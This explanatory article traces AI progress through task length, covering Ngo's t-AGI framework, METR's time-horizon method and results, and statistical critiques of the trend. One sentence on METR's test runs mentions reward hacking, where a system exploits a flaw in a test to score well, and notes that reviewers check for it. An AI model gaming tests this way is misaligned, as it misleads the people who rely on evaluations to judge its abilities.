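# How AI comes to match humans on ever-longer tasks, and why this makes progress hard to forecast

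## The idea: human-level AI at one second, one minute, one hour

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do more or less any mental work a person can do. Forecasters mostly treat it as a threshold and try to predict the date when machines will reach it, but definitions differ on where the threshold lies. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several: the founding charter of the AI company OpenAI refers to "most economically valuable work", while researchers surveying experts often ask about machines that could do the work of most professions as well as an ordinary practitioner.

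Real systems fit such thresholds badly because they are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult, using tests adapted from psychology across ten domains of cognition. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 27% and its successor GPT-5 scores 57%, with strong results on knowledge and very weak ones on storing long-term memories. Unlike a threshold, a score can show partial progress, but an employer would struggle to tell from a score of 57% how much work to hand over.

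Progress toward human-level AI can also be measured by task length, meaning the time a skilled person takes to do a task, however long the machine takes. The shortest tasks are things a person can do in one second, such as recognising a dog in a photograph. Longer ones take a person ten seconds, a minute, an hour or a day. On this view, machines reach human level repeatedly, first on short tasks and later on longer ones, and none of these events is the arrival of AGI.

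### The one-second rule

The idea began with very short tasks. In 2015 Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, explained in MIT Technology Review's *Ilya Sutskever, 29* why artificial neural networks (programs built from layers of simple, brain-inspired units) could mimic human vision. People recognise what they see in a fraction of a second, but a neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so the brain has time for only about ten steps in sequence in a tenth of a second. A network with ten layers also performs ten steps in sequence. If the brain can recognise an object in that many steps, a big enough network should be able to as well. This argument is good for tasks done at a glance, but much less reassuring for an hour of thought, in which each step depends on thousands of earlier ones.

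A year later Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave business readers a similar rule. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) wrote that if a typical person needs "less than one second of thought" for a mental task, AI can probably automate it now or soon. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online. The rule followed from the technology of the day. Ng explained that almost all recent progress came from software that learns from many labelled examples to turn an input quickly into a simple response, which is roughly what a person does in a second. He cautioned that one-second tasks are often part of a larger business process, and that somebody still has to work out how they fit into it. He repeated the rule to Fortune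 (2017) two months later.

Ng set a single threshold, at one second, and made no claim about when it would change. Richard Ngo, a different researcher with a similar name, focused on that change.

### Ngo's definition

Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance and forecasting at OpenAI, rejected the idea that one either has AGI or lacks it (interview with Filan, 2022, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*). He expected systems that outperform people on tasks that take five minutes or an hour, possibly even a day, to come before systems that can do tasks that take people six months or a year, such as long-term research or starting a company.

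The exact version came a year later. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, gives the name t-AGI to any system that, across most kinds of cognitive work, "beats most human experts who are given time t" for the job. The letter t stands for any length of time, so there can be a 1-second AGI, a 1-hour AGI and so on. Ngo gave examples of what each would have to do better than the experts:

| Time t | Examples of the tasks |
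|---|---|
| 1 second | Quick trivia answers; basic physical intuition (what happens if I push a string?); recognising objects in pictures; noticing that a sentence is ungrammatical |
| 1 minute | Questions about a short text or video; common-sense reasoning; blurring an image in Photoshop; looking up a fact; defending an opinion |
| 1 hour | Exams and problem sets; short articles; most white-collar tasks, such as a diagnosis or a legal opinion; therapy; errands online; the rules of an unfamiliar game |
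| 1 day | Insightful essays; business negotiations; real skill at a new game or program; a new app; a scientific experiment; the review of a paper |
| 1 month | Medium-term plans, such as founding a startup; supervision of a large project; proficiency in a new field; a new operating system; a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The last row needs a defence, since some human projects take far longer than a year. Ngo argued that people can nearly always break such projects, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, into parts, and that someone can work on one part without the full context of the whole, even if that context would help. So the scale has a top, though it is unclear where. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), estimated that lengths beyond around one month stop meaning much for a system that succeeds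 80% of the time.

The definition uses the word "most" twice, which makes the bar lower than it first looks. If "most" means more than half, a 1-hour AGI could do worse than the experts on a third of all one-hour tasks and still qualify. Checking whether a system qualifies would also take a fair sample of all cognitive tasks, which nobody has. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this problem for every definition that rests on beating people at a set of tasks, because whoever makes the claim also picks the tasks. Ngo's definition is open to the same objection.

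For Ngo, t is the time given to the human, and more time raises the standard the AI has to meet. In the discussion under his post, he agreed that AI would soon summarise a very long book passably, but thought it would be significantly longer before AI could beat the summary a median expert could write in a month. The same assignment can therefore fall at several points on the scale, depending on how good the result has to be. Task length in the ordinary sense is easier to measure because it applies to tasks with a definite finish, such as fixing a bug. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, is based on timings of people who completed the tasks.

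### What the definition leaves out

Ngo's time limit applies only to the human. He was comparing "what AIs can do in any amount of time" with what people can do in a limited time. A 1-hour AGI might take two minutes or a week to do work that takes a person an hour, and it might run as one copy or as a thousand in parallel. People often misread "a one-hour task" as one that takes the AI an hour.

He left out the amount of computation for a similar reason. He suggested that the principled way to count it would be as the fraction of the world's computing power the system needs for the task. But he expected this to matter little in most cases, because the hard part is doing the task at all, and a system that could do it would almost always need a negligible fraction. This is a guess about how much computing is needed, and the definition does not depend on it. A system that used a million dollars'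 worth of computing to match one hour of a lawyer's work would still count as having matched it, even if it were too expensive for an employer to use.

Ngo also deliberately chose experts over laypeople. Most people have barely played chess or written a line of code, so saying that a machine beats "most humans" at either is vague and not very interesting. The typical person was a reasonable yardstick for Ng's rule, because nearly everybody has had a lifetime of practice at seeing, but for tasks that take an hour or a day the comparison needs somebody who knows the work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* supports Ngo here, arguing that when a definition leaves "human" unspecified, its apparent success depends on an unstated choice of a favourable comparison group. Ngo doubted that the experts' exact level of expertise would matter much. However, he measured time only from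 the start of the task, so an expert's years of training do not count towards t, and the researcher Steven Byrnes objected that this hides much of what people do with their time.

Ngo added a second number to describe machines that are better than any one person. A (t, n)-AGI outperforms any group of n people working together on a task for time t. He uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outperform all of humanity working together for a year. Nobody could run that comparison, so at this extreme the notation defines a level of ability but can't be used to test for it.

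Ngo also expected that, for any t, the first systems to match experts on tasks of length 100t would be far better than any human at tasks of length t. If he is right, the first AI to match experts on a 100-hour project, or about two and a half working weeks, will already be far better than any human at one-hour tasks. It would then be normal for a system to be superhuman at short tasks and inadequate at long ones.

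### Why length should be the hard part

This framework is more than a set of labels only if tasks get harder for machines as they get longer. Ngo thought they do, for different kinds of reasons.

Ngo began with coherence, the ability to pursue one aim across many steps, remember why each step matters and notice when the plan has gone wrong. This is very difficult, and humans still struggle with it even though, he assumed, evolution selected hard for it. Readers of the post debated that assumption. One pointed out that people had to plan months ahead long before farming, to decide where to live and hunt. Another replied that humans have had abstract thought for only about 50,000 years, too short a time for evolution to have improved it much, so our trouble with long plans is poor evidence that machines will find them hard. That reply seems strong to me, but it addresses only the evolutionary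 part of Ngo's case.

His next reason applies to large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. They work best on material that resembles their training data. Each step of a long task adds to what the model must respond to, including its own earlier output and mistakes, until the situation is unlike any in its training. Ngo had made the same connection between length and generality when he spoke to Filan. A system can rely on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, he said, but over long stretches of time it needs something that can "get more out of less".

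The remaining reasons concern training. Practice on long tasks takes much more computation, which Ajeya Cotra had modelled in a well-known report on AI timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy. It also takes more calendar time, so it yields less data. In a day, one copy of a system working at human pace can attempt 86,400 one-second tasks or one day-long task, and it learns whether it succeeded at the long task only at the end. Running more copies helps, but it doesn't shorten the wait. Ngo also mentioned that the designs of 2023 might be bad at long tasks, though he put little weight on this because he expected researchers to find fixes.

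The argument from computation has held up less well than the others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later check against data from 2020 to 2025 found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Even if training on long tasks takes a lot of compute, it can happen early if the available compute grows fast enough. Such training may also be less necessary than Ngo supposed. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than Ngo, thought developers could train mostly on short tasks and add a little practice on long ones.

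Ngo judged that the AI systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, were close to being 1-minute AGIs, and were a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. He did not base these judgments on a test suite, and he called the framework's value an empirical matter. He had come up with the framework two years earlier and felt that events since then had fitted it, but he warned readers about selection bias, because he would not have published it if he had changed his mind.

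### What this means for a forecaster

If AI advances along a scale of task length, a forecaster can ask how far along it is and how fast it is moving, which is an improvement on waiting for a single date. But the picture brings difficulties of its own:

- There is no single event to watch for, and opinion can swing wildly while the technology moves steadily. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a rush towards early dates for AGI around the start of 2025, a retreat later that year and another rush in early 2026, during a period in which AI simply became a bit more useful every month.
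- The steps may be unequal. Ngo told Filan that each tenfold increase in length should be about as hard as the one before, but this was a rough expectation and he offered no measurement for it.
- Short successes may not add up to long ones. A system that does sixty one-minute tasks well can still fail at an hour's work, where one early mistake may spoil everything after it.
- The same system can handle very different lengths in different kinds of work, so one value of t may describe none of them well.
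- The effects can arrive late. As Ng warned about one-second tasks, a machine may do its part of a process perfectly while people still have to do the rest.
- The rate of growth may itself change. Greenblatt saw a plausible case for growth slightly faster than exponential. Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on January 14 of that year, and by the next month, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), her numbers for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

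## How task length is measured, and the record from 2019 to 2026

Ngo described a scale of task lengths but had no test for placing an AI system on it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published such a test for software work in March 2025. METR estimates each system's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it expects the system to succeed half the time.

METR chose to measure length because it might explain why the AI systems of the time, whose abilities were growing very fast, could not reliably do even the fairly low-skilled computer work of a remote assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, suggests that AI agents (systems that carry out actions as well as answer questions) often have the skill for each step but struggle to string many steps together. If that is right, a test should vary the number of steps, and the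 time a task takes a human is a rough stand-in for that number.

Measuring tasks by how long they take humans also puts very different models on one scale, which runs from seconds to days. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) are useful for only a few years. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, would score close to zero on a test that challenges a 2025 model, and the 2025 model would get nearly everything right on a test easy enough for GPT-2.

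### Building the tasks and timing people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes METR's original suite of 170 tasks, which come from three collections. METR wrote 66 of them to measure early models. Each of these is a single step that takes a person between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, and people get eight hours for each.

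| Human time | Sample task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a simulation of molecules |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool that tests trades on past data run 30 times faster, by writing custom code for graphics chips, without changing what the tool does |

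A ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as setting up a common package. The shortest jobs that could stand alone as paid work take about an hour, and eight-hour tasks are valuable projects. Each task comes with instructions and files, and code scores the result. Automatic scoring makes hundreds of attempts practical, but it excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

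To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals from the relevant fields. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. It paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than the other testers. For tasks that take only a few seconds, METR timed its own employees with a special web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt. The 2025 paper uses more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For 21 tasks without human timings, METR used its researchers' estimates.

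The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people finish a task in one hour, one hour and eight hours, the ordinary average is three hours and 20 minutes, mostly because of the one slow person. The geometric mean is two hours, the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8. METR prefers the geometric mean because people's times on a task tend to differ by multiples, and because it predicts the success of AI models better than the ordinary average does.

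For RE-Bench, by contrast, METR set the task length in advance by telling people to get the best score they could in eight hours. The pass mark for the AI was the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours.

METR measures a task's length from successful human attempts only, and just 286 of the 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. METR thinks many of the failures had little to do with difficulty, because its pay scheme gave people a reason to guess quickly or to quit early for a task where they expected to earn more. But the people who finish a hard task may well be the faster ones, and METR suspects that its lengths are too short for the longer tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. That would make the AI systems look weaker than they are.

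The times for short tasks also include a lot of overhead. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A "ten-minute task" may therefore involve only a few minutes of work on the problem itself.

### From test runs to a horizon

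An AI model on its own only produces text, so METR combines it with a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools such as a command line and passes the results back to it. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the system on the real ones. The 2025 paper used about eight independent runs per task. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, now lists six runs per task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test. A full evaluation takes about a thousand runs and at least a week or two.

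Each run ends as a pass or a fail. If a task allows partial scores, a run passes when it reaches a score chosen to represent human performance. METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. If a suite has 16 crossword tasks, each counts a quarter as much as a task that resembles no others, so together they count as four tasks.

METR then fits a success curve to each system's results. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If t is the task length, the curve is

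log-odds of success = α − β·log₂(t)

The term log₂(t) goes up by one each time the task length doubles. With t in minutes, α is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall with each doubling. A larger β therefore means that success drops off faster as tasks get longer. Logistic regression finds the α and β that best fit the system's passes and failures.

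The horizons follow from the formula. At a 50% chance the odds are 1 to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Setting α − β·log₂(t) to zero gives log₂(t) = α/β, and so

50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

At an 80% chance the odds are 4 to 1, so the log-odds must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Solving for t as before gives

80% horizon = 2^((α − ln 4)/β)

For example, a system with α = 6 and β = 0.6, with t in minutes, has a 50% horizon of 2^10, or 1,024 minutes, which is about 17 hours. The exponent for its 80% horizon is (6 − 1.39)/0.6, or about 7.7, which gives 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. On the same curve, the system has a 92% chance of success on a one-hour task, 66% on an eight-hour task and 32% on a 40-hour task. Its chance of success declines gradually with task length, with no sudden drop at 17 hours.

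The 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon is 2^(ln 4/β), so the ratio depends only on β. It is about 5 in this example, and METR found ratios of four to six in the models it tested. The horizon therefore depends heavily on how much reliability is required. At 99%, the same imaginary system has a horizon of only about five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

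The method assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of the time they take humans. Averaged over all the models in the 2025 paper, success does fall with the logarithm of human time, which accounts for about four fifths of the variation. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30.

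### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a 17-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the system can work alone. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. Running for a long time doesn't raise a system's horizon either, because an agent that works for a week and produces nothing useful has failed the task.

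METR also counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share out the problems and never speak to each other. People tend to add the hours together and call it a 1,000-hour task. Searching ten million words of text for a few sentences is likewise a short task repeated many times. For long tasks, METR has in mind work like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to somebody who remembers the earlier repairs.

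The 50% is an average across tasks of a given length, not the system's chance of success on each one. Much of the uncertainty is about which tasks it will be given. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

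Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows the same pattern on longer work. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that METR's suite then had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably, ten at least some of the time, and five not at all. For somebody deciding what to delegate, this is better than an even chance of success on every task, provided they can learn which tasks belong to which group. But trying again often won't help, because the model fails some tasks every time.

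### The record

METR's 2025 paper covers 12 models, each among the best of its time. GPT-2's 50% horizon is two seconds, and that of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, is about 110 minutes. METR plotted the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and fitted a straight line, which means exponential growth. The horizon doubled every 207 days (about seven months), or grew by a factor of about 3.4 a year. The 80% horizons are much shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

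METR trusts the slope of this line more than any single horizon, because unusually easy tasks in a suite would raise every model's estimate but barely change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (November 2026) supports this, since allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

METR's researchers also tried the method on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real problem reports in public software projects. Growth was again exponential, with a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. The researchers suspect the difference comes from SWE-bench's time labels, which are estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. These estimates are much too short for the easiest tasks, which makes the weaker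 models look worse than they were and the growth look steeper.

To see what had improved, the researchers read failed runs by two OpenAI models, 31 by a GPT-4 model and 32 by the newer o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 of its runs, while o1 did so in only two. o1 gave up too soon in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4, but its failures came on harder tasks, so these counts don't show that it was more prone to giving up. They do suggest that recovery from mistakes accounts for part of the growth in horizons, along with better reasoning and tool use.

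By the end of 2025 the suite had too few long tasks for the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision of January 2026, added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had human timings for only five of those and estimated the others. It re-tested 14 models, and the estimated growth since 2023 became faster:

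| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The early end of the top row could hardly have changed much, because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of re-testing them. The other rows changed because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer ones rose. For example, the horizon of the first version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so this part of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. However, both suites show much faster growth since 2024 than over the whole period, so the revision alone can't explain the acceleration. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and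 one of 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

The models of 2026 soon reached the limits of the new suite as well. When Cotra made her forecasts in January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was measured at about 12 hours. Writing in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra declined to take that figure literally because the suite had so few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives the same reason for building longer tasks, noting that most of those behind the original horizons had taken contractors eight hours or less. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

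In June METR (2026) tested another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to what the model could do, but didn't find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, although it still sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR judged the advance roughly in line with the trend, and thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

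METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports tests of public models on work that matters for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks take people far longer than those in the original suite, by METR's estimates, and that some are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results, citing the news outlet The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment.

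A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, multiplies the horizon by about ten in a year. It falls between the January 2026 estimate for the period since 2023 and the shorter one for the period since 2024, so the November result fits the faster growth of recent years and gives no clear sign of a further speed-up. Faisal compares it with a doubling roughly every four months on METR's original chart, a figure Newsroom America also gives, and this makes the growth look almost unchanged. But the 2025 paper's main figure was seven months, and four months is close to the January 2026 estimate for the period since 2023.

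The main estimates are as follows:

| System | Year | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, later suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | not re-tested |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
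| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | not tested | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | not tested | about a working week |

All the later estimates except GPT-6 Astra's come from the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. None of them is precise to the minute. METR has published figures of 94, 110 and 121 minutes for o3, and in March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had affected its measurements. But errors of this size are small compared with the change over the whole period. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about 72,000-fold since GPT-2, or about 16 doublings in less than eight years.

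### Why a one-hour horizon is not a 1-hour AGI

METR's researchers took the idea of task length partly from Ngo, but they warn in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that a system with a one-month horizon would not necessarily be a 1-month AGI. Ngo's definition covers most kinds of cognitive work, while METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

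Even within software, the tasks are tidier than ordinary work. They involve no colleagues or competitors, the situation rarely changes unless the AI changes it, and a single mistake seldom ruins the whole attempt. METR also limits the time and the amount of text a system may use in each run, whereas Ngo set no limit on the AI's time.

The standard of success differs too. A t-AGI has to beat most experts who have time t, whereas METR's horizon only requires a system to reach the pass mark on half the tasks. The imaginary system with the 17-hour horizon would still fail about a third of eight-hour tasks. But the human testers often failed as well. When METR's researchers applied their own method to the testers, the "human horizon" came out at about an hour and a half, although they had paid people to work for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because of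 the pay scheme. Still, it means that a 50% success rate could be worse or better than what a typical expert would manage in the same time.

The people in the comparison have also never seen the code before, like a freelancer on the first day, and they get the same instructions as the AI. METR measured the effect of this unfamiliarity using a handful of real problems from one of its own software projects. Its contractors took between five and 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the code. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's fix still needed changes.

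The AI models in this experiment did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. So a two-hour horizon means two hours of work for a capable newcomer. An employee who knew the project well would finish that work in between seven and 24 minutes if the same ratios held elsewhere, but the experiment is too small to show that they do.

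## Why equal steps in task length are not equal steps in ability

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, so the step from three minutes to 30 minutes is as tall as the step from 30 minutes to five hours. Reading a straight line on this plot as steady progress assumes that a tenfold increase in task length is the same gain in ability anywhere on the scale. METR builds the same assumption into its success curve, whose slope, β, is the same for a doubling from three minutes to six as for one from four hours to eight.

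Converting scores into hours makes the same progress look much larger. A commenter showed this with results from 2025 in the discussion under *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a critique by the LessWrong writer shash42. OpenAI's o3 passed 66% of the tasks, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. Measured in hours, Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. A sceptic could say from the pass rates that a year of enormous investment had produced a gain of about ten percentage points. In the same discussion, a METR researcher, speaking personally, explained that both descriptions can fit the same test runs. The lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so when the models' raw scores rise at a roughly constant rate, the horizon grows exponentially. Whether the models' ability also grows in even steps depends on how the time a task takes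 humans relates to its difficulty for a machine.

### The flat stretch between two minutes and half an hour

In October 2026 the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested that relationship on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They started from METR's curve, with one β for all systems, and replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of it:

log-odds of success = α − β·f(log₂ t)

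The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, restricted mainly so that it never goes down as tasks get longer. All 26 systems share the same f, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI in the same way for each of them. If METR's assumption held exactly, f would be a straight line. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one to each system and got no better predictions.

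The second model uses item-response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. A task's difficulty is the value f gives for its length, plus one adjustment for its family of similar tasks and another for the task itself, so two 20-minute tasks can differ a lot in difficulty. A system's repeated runs at one task tend to end the same way, and the model allows for this. In 83% of the sets of runs, either every run passes or every run fails, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Eight runs at one task therefore give much less information than single runs at eight different tasks.

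Nguyen and Fithian fitted the models to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until they had predicted every family. Both models did better than METR's curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual systems it was too small to distinguish from chance.

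The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A small gain in ability there can therefore lengthen a system's horizon a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that difficulty rises by one point per doubling of task length in most places but by only a quarter of a point in the flat stretch. One extra point of ability would then take a system with a one-hour horizon to two hours, and a system with a two-minute horizon to 32 minutes.

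GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so a system with a 15-minute horizon stands almost two doublings above it on METR's chart. But according to Nguyen and Fithian, the success rates of two such systems, on tasks of any length, differ much less than success rates before and after other jumps. Some of their estimates for systems in this range fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, their curves nearly match METR's, so the small difference in the GPT-4 era gives no reason to doubt the growth of 2025 and 2026.

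They don't explain the flat stretch, which may be partly due to overhead in METR's shorter tasks. Reading the instructions, for example, makes a task longer for a person without making it much harder for a machine.

One of Nguyen and Fithian's results is more favourable to METR than the rest. Their item-response model gives each system an ability score, α, which needs no conversion into minutes. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than their own model's horizons did. This suggests that METR's chart may measure ability well but have some wrong times on its axis. Equal steps up the chart would then multiply the odds of success on every task by roughly the same factor. In that narrow sense they would be equal steps in ability, though not in the length of task a system can do.

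Nobody knows the shape of f for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the line should stay straight beyond 30 hours, where their data end. If f has another flat stretch among week-long tasks, a modest improvement in ability will look like a sudden leap, while in a steep stretch the same improvement would look like a stall.

### Errors in the human times

METR's curve treats the length of each task as exactly known. In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR examined this assumption by using tasks that several people had completed to estimate how much completion times vary. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. Averaging four successful attempts reduces that factor to about 1.7. But Nguyen and Fithian report that METR has no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. Barry found that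 about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task that an expert puts at eight hours could plausibly take anywhere from two to 32 hours.

These errors probably make the longest task times too long on average, because a task is more likely to end up among the longest in the suite if its time is an overestimate. The horizons of the best models are then probably too long as well. Barry tried two corrections. The simpler one, capping every task at eight hours, lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. The other was to add more random error to the human times, see how the horizons changed, and extrapolate back to estimate the horizons that error-free times would give. This cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to seven hours and 38 minutes. That estimate is very rough, because the same amount of added error sometimes had no effect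 and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%. Barry could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. The correction made little difference for models before Opus 4.5.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 carries the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and doubling times. It accounts for people's failed attempts, the small number of attempts at each task, and the guesswork in the times for tasks nobody completed, all of which METR's calculation ignores. This makes the confidence intervals around the horizons 14% wider, assuming the errors differ from task to task. If all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours would become about five hours or about 28.

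Counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which fits METR's suspicion that its times for hard tasks are too short. Barry's corrections lower the horizons but don't count the failed attempts. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the reanalysis, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so it moves the predicted date for reaching a given horizon by only about five months at the rate METR estimated in January 2026 for the period since 2023.

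The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks along the scale, and ErnestScribbler describes one possible error of this kind. METR's stronger testers may have taken the harder tasks and finished them faster than the other testers would have. Long tasks would then look too short compared with short ones, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this. The effect on the long-run trend would probably be modest. The horizon doubled almost eight times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, so if this error had hidden one more doubling, the true doubling time would be about a tenth shorter. The same error would matter much more over a single year, when the horizon doubles only two or three times.

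### Why the top of the scale blurs

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that models failed. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite has few tasks of eight hours or more and none above 30 hours. Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

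METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping. It draws task families, then tasks, then runs at random from the real results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the horizon from that sample. It does this many times and measures how widely the horizons spread. When the suite has few long tasks, some samples contain hardly any tasks that the model fails, so the fitted curve doesn't fall to 50% until the tasks are very long. Adding long tasks narrows the intervals. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit was 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite and 2.3 times the estimate on the larger one.

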